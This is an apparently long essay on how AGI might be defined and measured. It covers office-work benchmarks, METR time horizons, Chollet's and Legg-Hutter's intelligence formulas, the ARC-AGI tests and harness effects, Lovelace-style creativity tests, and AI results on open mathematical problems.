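Epoch's study is small, and its graders were judging how well machines did the graders' own jobs. Epoch also employs people to do original research, which is a high standard for "ordinary office work". A firm that mostly needs invoices entered and meetings summarised might well have found several of the same models good enough. Even so, the study found a 17-point gap between Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which roughly tie on Epoch's general index of AI benchmarks.

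### Full marks and partial marks

Several newer benchmarks use longer tasks with more steps, and their results also depend heavily on whether partly finished work gets credit.

OSWorld 2.0 tests whether an AI can operate a computer. Its 108 jobs span desktop programs and websites, and the median job takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. According to Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0*, software checks each job at many points. An agent's full-completion score counts only the jobs in which it passed every check, and its partial score is the average share of checks it passed.

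In the first results, GPT-5.5 levelled off near 13%. The benchmark's paper, *OSWorld2.0*, attributes most failures to agents forgetting conditions they had been given, missing information that arrived halfway through, guessing when they should have asked the user, and not checking their work, rather than to problems with clicking and typing. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 72.6% for the much newer Astra, at about 40 minutes per task, and 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, at 75 minutes. These scores can be compared with the 13% only if they use the same scoring rule, because an agent could earn a partial-credit score of 72.6% while completing very few jobs.

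Agents' Last Exam covers a broader range of work. Its organisers, led by a group at Berkeley, asked experts in 55 sub-industries for projects they had already completed and turned these into tasks that a program can grade. At launch, Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam* reported that the best agent passed 26% of the tasks and that the average pass rate in the hardest group was 2.6%. On Snorkel AI's later leaderboard, Claude Opus 5.5 passes 38.2% and has a partial score of 63.2%, while GPT-6 Astra passes 34.2%. The cheaper GPT-6 Sol passes 32.2%, and its whole run cost $318, compared with $1,340 for Opus.

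Grading by program removes disagreements between graders, but it also limits the test to tasks a program can check. The choice of industries is also disputed. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) argue that GDPval and Agents' Last Exam were wrong to choose fields by their share of GDP or from an official list of occupations. They argue that much ordinary work can't justify the price of the best models, so a benchmark for those models should concentrate on fields such as chip design, biology and quantitative trading. Their benchmark, GDPx, leaves out government and real estate. That makes sense for choosing a model for expensive work, but it would be a bad way to test a work-based definition of AGI, which has to give weight to all paid work.

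AA-Briefcase, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, comes closer to the disorder of real office work. Its 91 tasks are divided among four simulated projects in fields such as product management and corporate strategy. Each project covers several simulated weeks, which the AI works through in order. The information it needs is scattered over thousands of files, including chat threads, emails and meeting transcripts. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that Claude Fable 5 did best, but satisfied every criterion on only 3% of the tasks. On about a third of the tasks, no model met even half the criteria.

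Full marks on every criterion may be too strict a standard, since few consultants would meet it. Without human scores on the same tasks, it is hard to judge how bad 3% is.

The most recent of these tests, ORGWorld, simulates a nine-hour working day in which the agent's duties change and it must follow the organisation's rules. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, while 13 of the 18 models tested completed less than 20%. The claim that AI can do a day's office work may therefore be true of one company's best model but of almost no others on the market.

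### METR's time horizon

All the scores so far are percentages, which are hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the tasks were. METR's time horizon includes difficulty in the result. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, in human working time, that an AI agent is predicted to complete at a given success rate. A 50% time horizon of two hours means the agent should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a human expert two hours. The agent usually finishes much sooner than the expert would.

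To get the figure, METR pays skilled professionals to do the tasks and records how long they take. It then runs each AI agent six times on every task and fits a curve to the results. In simplified form the curve is:

P(t) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ H)^k)

P(t) is an AI's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t. H is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which P is one half. The number k determines how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer.

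METR put GPT-5, from August 2025, at 2 hours 17 minutes for 50% success. For 80% success the figure was only 25 minutes, as the forum user tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, noted at the time. These two values make k about 0.81, and the same curve then gives figures for stricter requirements:

| Success rate required | GPT-5's time horizon |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| 80% | 25 minutes |
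| 90% | about 9 minutes |
| 99% | about half a minute |

METR does not publish the last two rows, which are only as accurate as the curve used to calculate them. It considers a 99% horizon too hard to measure because that would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could distort the result. But it is fairly clear that the horizon shortens as the required reliability rises. GPT-5 could be described as doing two-hour tasks or nine-minute tasks, and most employers would want the figure for higher reliability.

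If the curve of success rate against task length keeps the same shape, an agent needs a 50% horizon of about 44 hours before it can do an eight-hour task 80% of the time. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) puts the doubling time on METR's original chart at four months. At that rate, agents would take about ten months to go from an eight-hour horizon at 50% to an eight-hour horizon at 80%. METR says the two horizons have followed very similar trends, though a commenter in an early 2026 discussion, *METR Time Horizons*, thought they had begun to separate.

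An 80% success rate is also an average, and the odds can vary from task to task. On tasks roughly as long as GPT-5's 50% horizon, METR found that the agent always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. A manager could safely delegate the reliable third if they knew which tasks those were, but would otherwise have to check everything.

The time a task takes a human is an imperfect measure of its difficulty for AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-analysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without METR's assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The lower rows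 of the table are also less reliable, because a small difference in an agent's ability can change its horizon a lot within that range.

METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so the time horizon is not a direct measure of routine knowledge work. The tasks are self-contained, and a program can grade them. The human times come from people new to the project, who would take longer than someone familiar with it. For these reasons METR rejects the conclusion that an AI with an eight-hour horizon can take over people's jobs. In METR's follow-up work, agents did much worse when graders judged the whole result instead of relying on automatic checks.

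The original tasks also no longer measure the best models reliably. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it included a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR updated its tests on 20 November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present the update in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose title also says that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America reports that METR added much longer tasks and some that call for judgment. In one, models had to design new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful.

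### Andrew Ng's Turing-AGI Test

Each of these benchmarks has a fixed list of tasks. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and founder of the education company DeepLearning.AI, proposes a test without one. In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, Ng argues that developers end up tuning their models to published test sets, at least indirectly, and that any fixed set covers only a small part of intelligence. The judge in Alan Turing's original test could ask anything. Ng wants to keep that freedom but have the judge test whether an AI can do work instead of whether it can pass for a person.

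In Ng's "Turing-AGI Test", an AI or a skilled professional gets a computer with internet access and ordinary software, such as a browser and a video-call program. A judge designs several days of work and doesn't reveal it beforehand. For example, the test-taker might train as a call-centre operator and then take real calls, with feedback along the way. The AI passes if it does the work as well as the skilled professional.

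Ng's proposed test, in which a judge chooses the tasks, would catch several weaknesses that fixed benchmarks miss. The AI would have to learn the job during the test, take corrections and cope with whatever the judge thought of next. The test would also be very expensive and hard to repeat. Two judges could set jobs of quite different difficulty, so if one AI passed with one judge and another AI failed with the other, the results would not show which AI was better. A large panel of judges would help, but they would still have to agree on how many jobs an AI may fail before it no longer counts as general, which the proposal leaves open.

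### Colleagues, responsibility and months on the job

Even a task that takes several days is short compared with a job. In GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and APEX-Agents, the AI gets one brief, can't ask anyone questions and submits its work once. People at work spend much of their time finding out what the client or the boss wants. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* also lists meetings, industry gossip over lunch and slowly earning a client's trust as parts of a job. OpenAI acknowledged something similar when it published GDPval, writing that most jobs are "more than just a collection of tasks".

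Simulations can add some of this. AA-Briefcase has old chat threads and ORGWorld has company rules, but an agent in a simulation has no colleagues who remember how it behaved last month. It also doesn't have to deal with its own earlier decisions for long. An employee who sets up a confusing filing system in January will still be searching through it in June, but an agent's test ends before anyone needs to find a file.

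Responsibility is harder to test, because the test needs real consequences. Mollick came close to such a test when he told Fable 5.2 to start a business that would earn at least $20,000 a year and need no more than 20 minutes of his time each month. The model screened 22 ideas and chose a newsletter that would tell equipment sales representatives which park and water projects local governments were planning. It read the public agendas of 201 cities and counties for the first issues, and wrote a marketing plan that would have impressed Mollick from a team of MBA students. Then it asked for permission to start sending records requests to local governments. Mollick told it to build a demonstration instead, because he worried that the business would charge customers for a poor product.

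## Defining AGI as the ability to learn unfamiliar tasks

Under a learning-based definition, a system qualifies as AGI when it can learn new tasks as efficiently as a human, and the skills it already has matter little. An office-work benchmark doesn't measure this efficiency, because an AI gets the same score whether it learned the job from three examples or three million.

François Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, made the best-known argument for this view while working at Google.

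### Buying skill with data

Chollet objects to judging AI by its skill at particular tasks, such as chess. With enough built-in knowledge or training data, a developer can give a system almost any level of skill at one task without making it any better at others. A chess program's strength is mainly evidence of how clever its programmers were, whereas a person who plays well must have learned the game, and could presumably have learned many other things with the same ability.

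Chollet concludes that no single task can show that a machine is intelligent, unless the task is to learn a wide range of other tasks. By this reasoning, even proving a famous conjecture would not be enough, because judging the system's intelligence would also require knowing how much similar mathematics it was trained on.

Chollet therefore defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. In simplified form, the formula is:

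intelligence = average over tasks of [value × skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)]

Skill is how well the system ends up doing the task. Generalisation difficulty, which runs from 0 to 1, is how far the solution goes beyond what would have been enough in training. It is 0 if the simplest method that worked on the practice examples also works in the test. Priors are the share of the solution the system has before it starts learning, and experience is the relevant new information it receives while learning. The value term lets a tester ignore tasks that mean nothing to people. The full formula averages over the different courses of training a system might get, so a system that learns a task only half the time gets roughly half the credit.

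Suppose two systems reach a skill of 80 at an unfamiliar board game, and the value term is 1. The first is a near-beginner with priors of 0.1, experience of 0.3 and a generalisation difficulty of 0.5, so it scores 80 × 0.5 ÷ 0.4 = 100. The second has already trained on thousands of similar games. Its priors are 0.7 and it needs only 0.1 of experience, but the game is less new to it, so its generalisation difficulty is 0.2. It scores 80 × 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 20, even though it plays as well as the first.

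Irrelevant knowledge, such as a board-game program's knowledge of cooking, barely lowers a system's score under this formula. The formula also leaves out time, energy and computing power, although Chollet suggests that other researchers might add them.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, doubts that learning efficiency covers everything people mean by intelligence, but accepts it as one sign of intelligence. Chollet does not claim that his definition is the only correct one either. His formula would be a poor guide to hiring, since it counts a surgeon's years of practice as priors, which lower the surgeon's score for operating.

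### Universal intelligence

Twelve years earlier, Shane Legg, who had suggested the name "AGI", and Marcus Hutter had tried to define machine intelligence without reference to humans at all. Their formula, in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), adds up an agent's performance in every environment that a computer could simulate:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment, meaning anything that responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards. One of their examples is a game in which a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and keeps the coins if the guess is right. V is the total reward, at most 1, that the agent can expect in that environment. K is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so one that takes 20 more bits to describe counts for about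 a millionth as much.

There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter favour the simple ones because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Most people would continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same numbers and gives 58. An agent that bets on simple patterns will do well under Legg and Hutter's weighting. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to measure decisions across a wide range of environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Without that principle, the weights need some other justification, and different weights could rank the same agents differently.

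Deep Blue scores very low under this definition because it is superb in one fairly complex environment, chess, but useless in nearly all others. Even a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have worked well would score higher.

Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because it depends on the lengths of shortest programs. To be certain that a program is the shortest one that does a job, you would have to know what every shorter program does. Some of those run for ever, and no general method can identify all the ones that do. Legg and Hutter accept this and present their formula as a definition, leaving the test for later. Legg and Veness (2011) then tried to develop a practical version in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. Chollet's formula has the same difficulty, because its terms for priors, experience and generalisation also depend on the lengths of shortest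 programs.

The two definitions differ in how they treat knowledge that a system has from the start. Legg and Hutter's measure rewards good results however they are produced, so an agent gains from starting with useful knowledge, whereas Chollet's marks the agent down for it. The definitions also differ in how closely they are tied to humans. Chollet limits the tasks to those that matter to humans, while Legg and Hutter suspect that humans might not score especially well on their measure, since much of the brain is specialised for handling information from human senses.

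### Coloured grids

Chollet's 2019 paper introduced a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the test-taker has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. In one puzzle, the first grid has green outlines on a black background. In the second, the black cells that an outline encloses have turned yellow, while the inside of an outline with a gap stays black. The test-taker then has to apply the rule to a new grid.

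The puzzles require only ideas that people have from early childhood, such as objects, small numbers and the difference between inside and outside. Every puzzle has its own rule, so memorising old answers should not help. Chollet wanted people and machines to start with similar knowledge (the "priors" in his formula).

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the grids but required more steps. Its puzzles often have several rules that apply in sequence, or symbols whose meaning the test-taker must infer. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a technical report by the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, people take about 30 seconds on average to solve a puzzle from the first version and about 300 seconds to solve one from the second. The best entry in the 2025 competition solved 24% of the second version's private puzzles, at $0.20 per puzzle (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026).

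By November 2026, ARC Prize listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 98.5% on the first version and 95.8% on the second. Some of that skill may have come from training on similar puzzles. When ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the prompt gave the grids as numbers and mentioned neither ARC nor colours. Yet the model's reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which is the code ARC uses. The *ARC-AGI-3* report takes this as strong evidence that ARC data was well represented in the model's training. It also describes how a developer could have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, check its own solutions and train on the successful ones. The private puzzles would then closely resemble puzzles the model had trained on, even if it had never seen those exact ones.

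An ARC score includes skill and some generalisation, the numerator of Chollet's fraction, but nobody divides it by the amount of training. Mithil Vakde argues in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* that the puzzles are still unsolved as a test of learning from little data, if one ignores large language models and systems trained on many artificial puzzles. Vakde trained a small model from scratch in an hour and a half, and it scored 44% on the first version and 7% on the second. Such models are improving. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that one with 76 million parameters, also trained from scratch, reached 36% on the second version's public leaderboard.

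### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 simple video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and has a few controls, such as pressing keys or clicking a cell. Nobody explains the rules or what counts as winning. The player has to experiment, work out what the objects do, guess the goal and plan how to reach it. The first level of each game is easy enough to serve as a tutorial, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The games contain no words, numerals or cultural symbols.

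People seem to do this easily, but the claim that humans can solve 100% of the games means that ARC Prize kept a game if at least two of the ten members of the public who tried it finished every level. For each level, ARC Prize ranks the people who completed it by the number of actions they used and takes the upper median, such as the third-best of five, as the human baseline.

An AI's score depends on how many actions it takes compared with that baseline. *Schema* (2026), a paper on a system for playing the games, sets out the rule, which for a single completed level is:

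level score = (human actions ÷ AI actions)², up to a maximum of 1.15

An AI that takes 100 actions where the baseline is 10 scores 1%. Level two counts twice as much as level one, level three counts three times as much, and so on. A game's total score cannot exceed the weighted share of levels completed, so very fast play on early levels cannot make up for failing later ones.

Squaring the ratio heavily penalizes slow learners. An AI that finishes all six levels of a game with twice as many actions as a human scores 25%. One that matches the human on the first four levels and then gets stuck scores 48%, because (1 + 2 + 3 + 4) ÷ 21 is 0.48. Many people would say the first AI understood the game better.

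Only moves in the game count as actions. An AI can reason for as long as its operator will pay, so the score measures how much the AI learns from each move but not how much computing that takes.

### Which of Astra's scores should count

The best model scored 0.5% when the games came out. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8%. In September, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on the 55 games it reserves for models that companies run on their own servers. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the "Provider Adapter", the harness that retains its earlier reasoning. It needed fewer actions than the median tested human on 96% of levels. ARC Prize observed that Astra turned the games into logical rules and developed its own shorthand to track them.

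An AI could score 62.7% by finishing every level with about 26% more actions than the human baseline, or by playing most games perfectly and getting nowhere in the rest. Astra's score therefore does not mean that it failed to learn 37% of the games.

The harness mattered more than the amount of reasoning. With the standard harness, Astra's score rose from 38.6% at medium effort to 62.7% at maximum effort. With the adapter, it was above 98% at both settings. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that the score with the adapter was still 96.7% with reasoning switched off. There was little reasoning to preserve in that case, so much of the adapter's benefit probably came from keeping a fuller history of the game.

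ARC Prize has good reason to be wary of harnesses, because a programmer who knows the games can build solutions into the software, and the score then reflects the programmer's intelligence. In one early trial, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% on a variant of one game without a harness and 97.1% with a harness that researchers had developed on a few of the public games. On another game, it scored 0% with or without the harness. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, reports that existing models reached 99% on the 25 public games with a harness called Schema. Schema has the model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happens in the game, and use it to plan. However, the public games are easier than the non-public ones, and anyone can study them before building a harness.

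The adapter is a different kind of harness because it contains nothing about the games. It lets the model keep its earlier work, which OpenAI had argued in July that agents should be able to do. The people in ARC Prize's tests could remember their previous moves and the thinking behind them. A fair comparison should allow the AI a working memory too, so the 99.9% result better reflects whether Astra can learn unfamiliar games as efficiently as a person.

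Constantin gives the harness too much credit in the headline. Retained reasoning and compression only tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score, which left it far below Astra's, so the newer model must have contributed a great deal. But Constantin is right that the comparison between Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8%, which spread after the launch, is misleading. Sol's figure came from the standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%, still eight times as high.

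The standard harness is useful for comparing models under the same conditions, but it can change which company appears to be ahead:

| Model | Standard harness | With provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Most of these figures are in Faisal's article. The 97.7% for Fable comes from ARC Prize's results table, which does not name the harness but gives the adapter scores for the other two models. Fable leads by 11 points in the column that would matter to a customer who has to use a bare interface, and trails by two in the column that would matter to one who can use the company's own software.

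Neither column includes cost. Astra's 99.9% run cost about $19,000, or some $340 per game. ARC Prize designed each game for people to solve in about 20 minutes, which would cost $10 at $30 an hour. Astra was therefore much more expensive than a person, although it used moves more efficiently.

### The December competition

ARC Prize's annual competition tests cheaper systems. The *ARC-AGI-3 Competition* rules forbid internet access during the test, which excludes models that run on a company's servers, and require prize-winners to publish their code. The foundation released the 2026 results on 4 December, and Faisal's article summarises them. Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, won the ARC-AGI-2 contest with 91.25%, compared with 24% for the previous year's winner. Four teams passed 85%. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%, and nobody won the $700,000 grand prize for a perfect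 score.

*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard for the games, using an open model and a single graphics card for nine hours. The agent tests its guesses about a game with short bursts of moves. It saves confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable code in files, which it can consult after the earlier conversation no longer fits in its memory. The model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, do not change in response to the test games.

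A system that anyone can download can now learn many of these games on modest hardware. But its designers built it for ARC, and Frieder attributes the result to many separate design and training choices. Under the principle behind ARC Prize's official leaderboard, that effort counts as human intelligence, so the competition is weaker evidence of general learning than Astra's result.

### Whether the goalposts moved

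Information Age reported that ARC Prize called Astra meaningful progress but added that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". The foundation defines AGI as a system that can learn any skill a human can, just as efficiently. Small games without language or other people cover only a few of those skills. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, made a similar point in comments to Information Age and suspects there will never be a single test for AGI.

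This caution invites the charge that the goalposts move whenever an AI reaches them. Each version of the test has also fallen faster than the one before:

| Version | Released | Early score | Best score by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | About 20% (2020 competition) | 98.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | 24% (2025 competition) | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 0.5% (best model at launch) | 100% |

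In 2019, Chollet answered an older form of the charge, the complaint that whenever a computer mastered something, such as draughts, critics would say it was not really thinking. He argued that this complaint confuses the process of intelligence with its product, because the programmers did the learning and the program is the result of it.

The record mostly supports ARC Prize. Its definition has stayed close to Chollet's since 2019, and it was already planning the games when the best competition entry on ARC-AGI-2 scored 24%. The *ARC-AGI-3* report defined beating the benchmark as matching human efficiency on unseen games, and did not claim that a system that did so would be AGI. ARC Prize did change one rule after the launch, in the AI systems' favour. It had said that official scores would use no harness, but it now publishes the adapter results as well.

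The critics still have a point, because the same report calls the gap between AI and humans a moving target by definition. A low ARC score is evidence against AGI, but a high score only leads to a new version of the test. Making new versions is reasonable if the process can end, for example when nobody can find a task that ordinary people learn quickly and AI does not. Walsh does not think Astra has reached that point, and expects people to find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot.

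ARC-AGI-4 may abandon that standard. According to Faisal, ARC Prize plans to release it in early 2027 and wants it to test whether AI can create new ideas. The March 2026 report had already listed innovation among the things machines lacked. But most people seldom invent anything, so they might not pass such a test. If they couldn't, ARC Prize would have replaced its definition of AGI based on learning with one based on discovery, and the charge would be fair.

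### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

ARC Prize uses human learning as its standard for generality. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that this is a mistake because humans are not general. Evolution made people good at what they needed to survive, such as moving around and making sense of what they see, and they cannot perceive their blind spots in other tasks. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player ever, but the paper concludes that he is good at chess only by human standards, since an ordinary computer can beat him easily.

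Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk reject this argument. They say it confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that a human brain could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues, including the AI researcher Yann LeCun, reply that real people have limited memory, time and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

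The reply is true, but most of those possible problems have no pattern that anyone could learn, so failing at them is weak evidence about a learner's ability. People also usually use "general" to compare one system with another. Legg and Hutter note that Kasparov could have adapted to a change in the rules of chess, while Deep Blue would have needed its programmers to adapt it. Kasparov was more general in that sense, even though both fall far short of handling every problem.

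Goldfeder and colleagues would replace AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", a system that can learn to outperform people at anything important they do, and to do useful things they cannot. It need not be able to do everything at once. They expect specialised systems to outperform general ones, since a system with limited resources can do better on a few tasks than on all of them. They would measure progress by how quickly a system adapts to a new task, so testers would not have to check an ever-growing list of jobs.

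Someone still has to decide which tasks are important, much as OpenAI's charter requires someone to decide which work is economically valuable. Speed of adaptation is also hard to interpret without knowing what a system learned beforehand. An AI that has trained on a thousand card games may pick up the next one in minutes because it has little left to learn. Chollet would give the system less credit for that speed, while Goldfeder and colleagues encourage developers to give systems broad knowledge of the world in advance so that they adapt faster. A business that only wants the new task done has no reason to make Chollet's adjustment, which matters more to anyone trying to predict how the system will handle a task unlike those in its training.

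## Defining AGI as the ability to make discoveries

Under a discovery-based definition, a machine that could quickly learn every existing job and game would not be AGI if it added nothing to human knowledge. On some readings, AI systems met this standard in 2026, although it sounds like the hardest one to meet, while the best of them still failed most of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index.

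### The Lovelace Test

In 1843 Ada Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's design for a mechanical computer, had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. Turing replied in 1950 that the better question was whether a machine could take people by surprise.

Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci, in *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test*, turned Lovelace's remark into a test in 2001. They thought the Turing test encouraged trickery, because programmers could pass it by fooling the judges. Riedl (2014), in *The Lovelace 2.0 Test of Artificial Creativity and Intelligence*, sets out their conditions. A machine passes if:

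- it produces some output, such as a story or an idea;
- it can repeat the process, so the output is not a fluke of faulty hardware;
- its designer, or someone with the designer's knowledge and resources, cannot explain how it produced the output.

Riedl reports the objection that no machine could ever pass, because anyone able to build it could also explain its output, given enough time. Even if the machine learns, the designer could work out what training data would produce that output.

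Engineers can explain in general how training produced a language model, but they usually can't trace why it wrote a particular line. If a general explanation is enough to fail a machine on the Lovelace Test, the Riemann proof fails. If the explanation has to be detailed, an old chatbot's limerick passes. Mind Matters' *Thinking Machines?* (2020) also points out that a surprising result need not be a creative one. In the AGI Society's table of proposed tests, the entry for GPT-6 Astra on the Lovelace Test is "Prior GPT evidence", with no result for Astra itself.

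Riedl's own version, Lovelace 2.0, is easier to run. A judge chooses a type of work and some requirements, such as a story in which aliens abduct a boy and a girl saves the world with the help of a talking cat. A referee vetoes anything unrealistic for an average person. The judge adds one requirement per round until the machine fails, and the score is the average number of rounds passed across all judges. If the machine fails in rounds 4, 6 and 9 with three different judges, it has passed 3, 5 and 8 rounds, an average of 5.3. (Riedl's formula averages the failing rounds by mistake and gives 6.3.)

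The growing list of requirements makes it hard to copy an existing story. But the story only has to be as good as an unskilled amateur's, so a machine could get a very high score without adding anything to human knowledge. Riedl also sets no pass mark.

### Hassabis's test

Demis Hassabis proposed a much higher standard. According to Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*, he would train an AI only on knowledge available up to 1911 and count it as AGI if it could arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Huxiu's *给 AI 一个 1901 年的世界，它能发明相对论吗？* (2026), an essay in Chinese, describes a version with a 1901 cut-off, where the target is special relativity, which Einstein published in 1905.

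The choice of version matters because by 1911 Einstein had already published special relativity and the idea that the effects of gravity and acceleration are indistinguishable over a small region. The geometry needed for general relativity was also in print. An AI with the later cut-off could read about all of these and would have to work out that they belonged together.

With the 1901 cut-off, the AI's training data would include two successful theories that conflict. In Newton's mechanics speeds add, while Maxwell's equations give light a fixed speed. Most physicists looked for a solution that kept the existing concepts of time and space. The AI would have to give up the assumption that time is the same for everyone.

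Hassabis still thinks AI lacks this kind of originality. In a conversation at MIT on 3 December 2026, which Zewe covers in *What does it mean to be a scientist* (2026), he named two gaps between current systems and AGI. Huxiu's *诺奖得主哈萨比斯最新访谈* (2026) lists them as inconsistency, since AI can do very hard tasks but get basic ones wrong, and a lack of real originality. Hassabis added that coming up with the Riemann hypothesis is often much harder than proving it.

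### Four abilities

"Innovation" can mean at least four abilities, and a system may have some without the others. The history of the Riemann hypothesis includes an example of each. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which equals zero at infinitely many points. Some of these zeros follow an obvious pattern, and the hypothesis is that all the others lie on one straight line. Their positions determine how regularly prime numbers are spread.

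| Ability | Example | Source of the question | Answer known beforehand? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering hard questions with known answers | Calculating the position of one zero in an exam | Examiner | Yes |
| Solving open problems that others have posed | Proving the hypothesis | Earlier researchers | No |
| Choosing which problems matter | Deciding that the zeros deserve years of work | The researcher | No |
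| Inventing new concepts | Extending zeta to complex numbers | Often nobody has asked it yet | No |

Leonhard Euler had studied the zeta function for ordinary numbers a century before Riemann. Riemann extended it to complex numbers, which have two components. Nobody could have stated the Riemann hypothesis without that extension.

### Questions with known answers

FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of original mathematics problems, tests the ability to answer hard questions. The people who wrote the problems know the answers, and a program can check what an AI submits. Tier 4, the hardest level, has problems like those specialists meet in research. Astra scored 97.6%, so the benchmark has little room left to measure improvement in the strongest models.

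Humanity's Last Exam also has expert-written questions with definite answers, and it covers many academic subjects. Astra scored 57.2% with tools, according to the AGI Society, much lower than its results in research-level mathematics. The exam includes fields in which a model cannot work out an obscure fact by calculation, and errors in the answer key could also lower the score.

A model that scored 100% on both tests would still not have discovered anything. It has to do real mathematics to solve an unpublished FrontierMath problem, because it cannot look up the answer, but the problem's author already knows that answer. The author has also made sure that the answer exists and that someone can reach it. Researchers don't have that assurance and can spend years trying to prove a statement that is false.

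### Open problems

AI systems have now solved many problems whose answers nobody knew. In the December 2026 analysis *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, the LessWrong writer djbinder ranked open problems in mathematics by how often papers mention them, and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than from 1992 to 2025 combined, and the earlier record for one year was four.

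In djbinder's top 300 problems, counterexamples make up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of the human results of the past decade. So the AI results there are not mostly counterexamples, which may take more patience than insight to find.

The ranking may also favour AI because problems that papers often mention are likely to have clear statements and many partial results to build on, and AI companies have good reason to try famous problems first. The figure of 32 is therefore not a fair estimate of how AI would do on a new, obscure question.

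One of the early successes was resolving the Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939. Roytburg (2026), in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*, reports that an AI model did this one afternoon in July and that others had verified the result by the next morning in London.

OpenAI followed with a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem on 8 September. Its paper *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that smooth fluid motion can develop a singularity, a point at which the equations break down, in finite time. The company also released the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported the problem as solved.

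The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the $1 million prize, states the Navier-Stokes problem in four versions. OpenAI's system proved the two that amount to a disproof, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026). In the proof, a smooth outside force sets a fluid in motion, so the proof doesn't show whether a fluid can break down without such a force. OpenAI has said it will not claim the prize.

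People chose the problems that OpenAI's model worked on. On 1 September, OpenAI set it to work on all six prize problems that were then open. "We didn't expect it to solve any," said the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown. The effort grew from roughly 100 AI agents to as many as 10,000. They exchanged 2.7 million messages and found the Navier–Stokes proof after about 88 hours.

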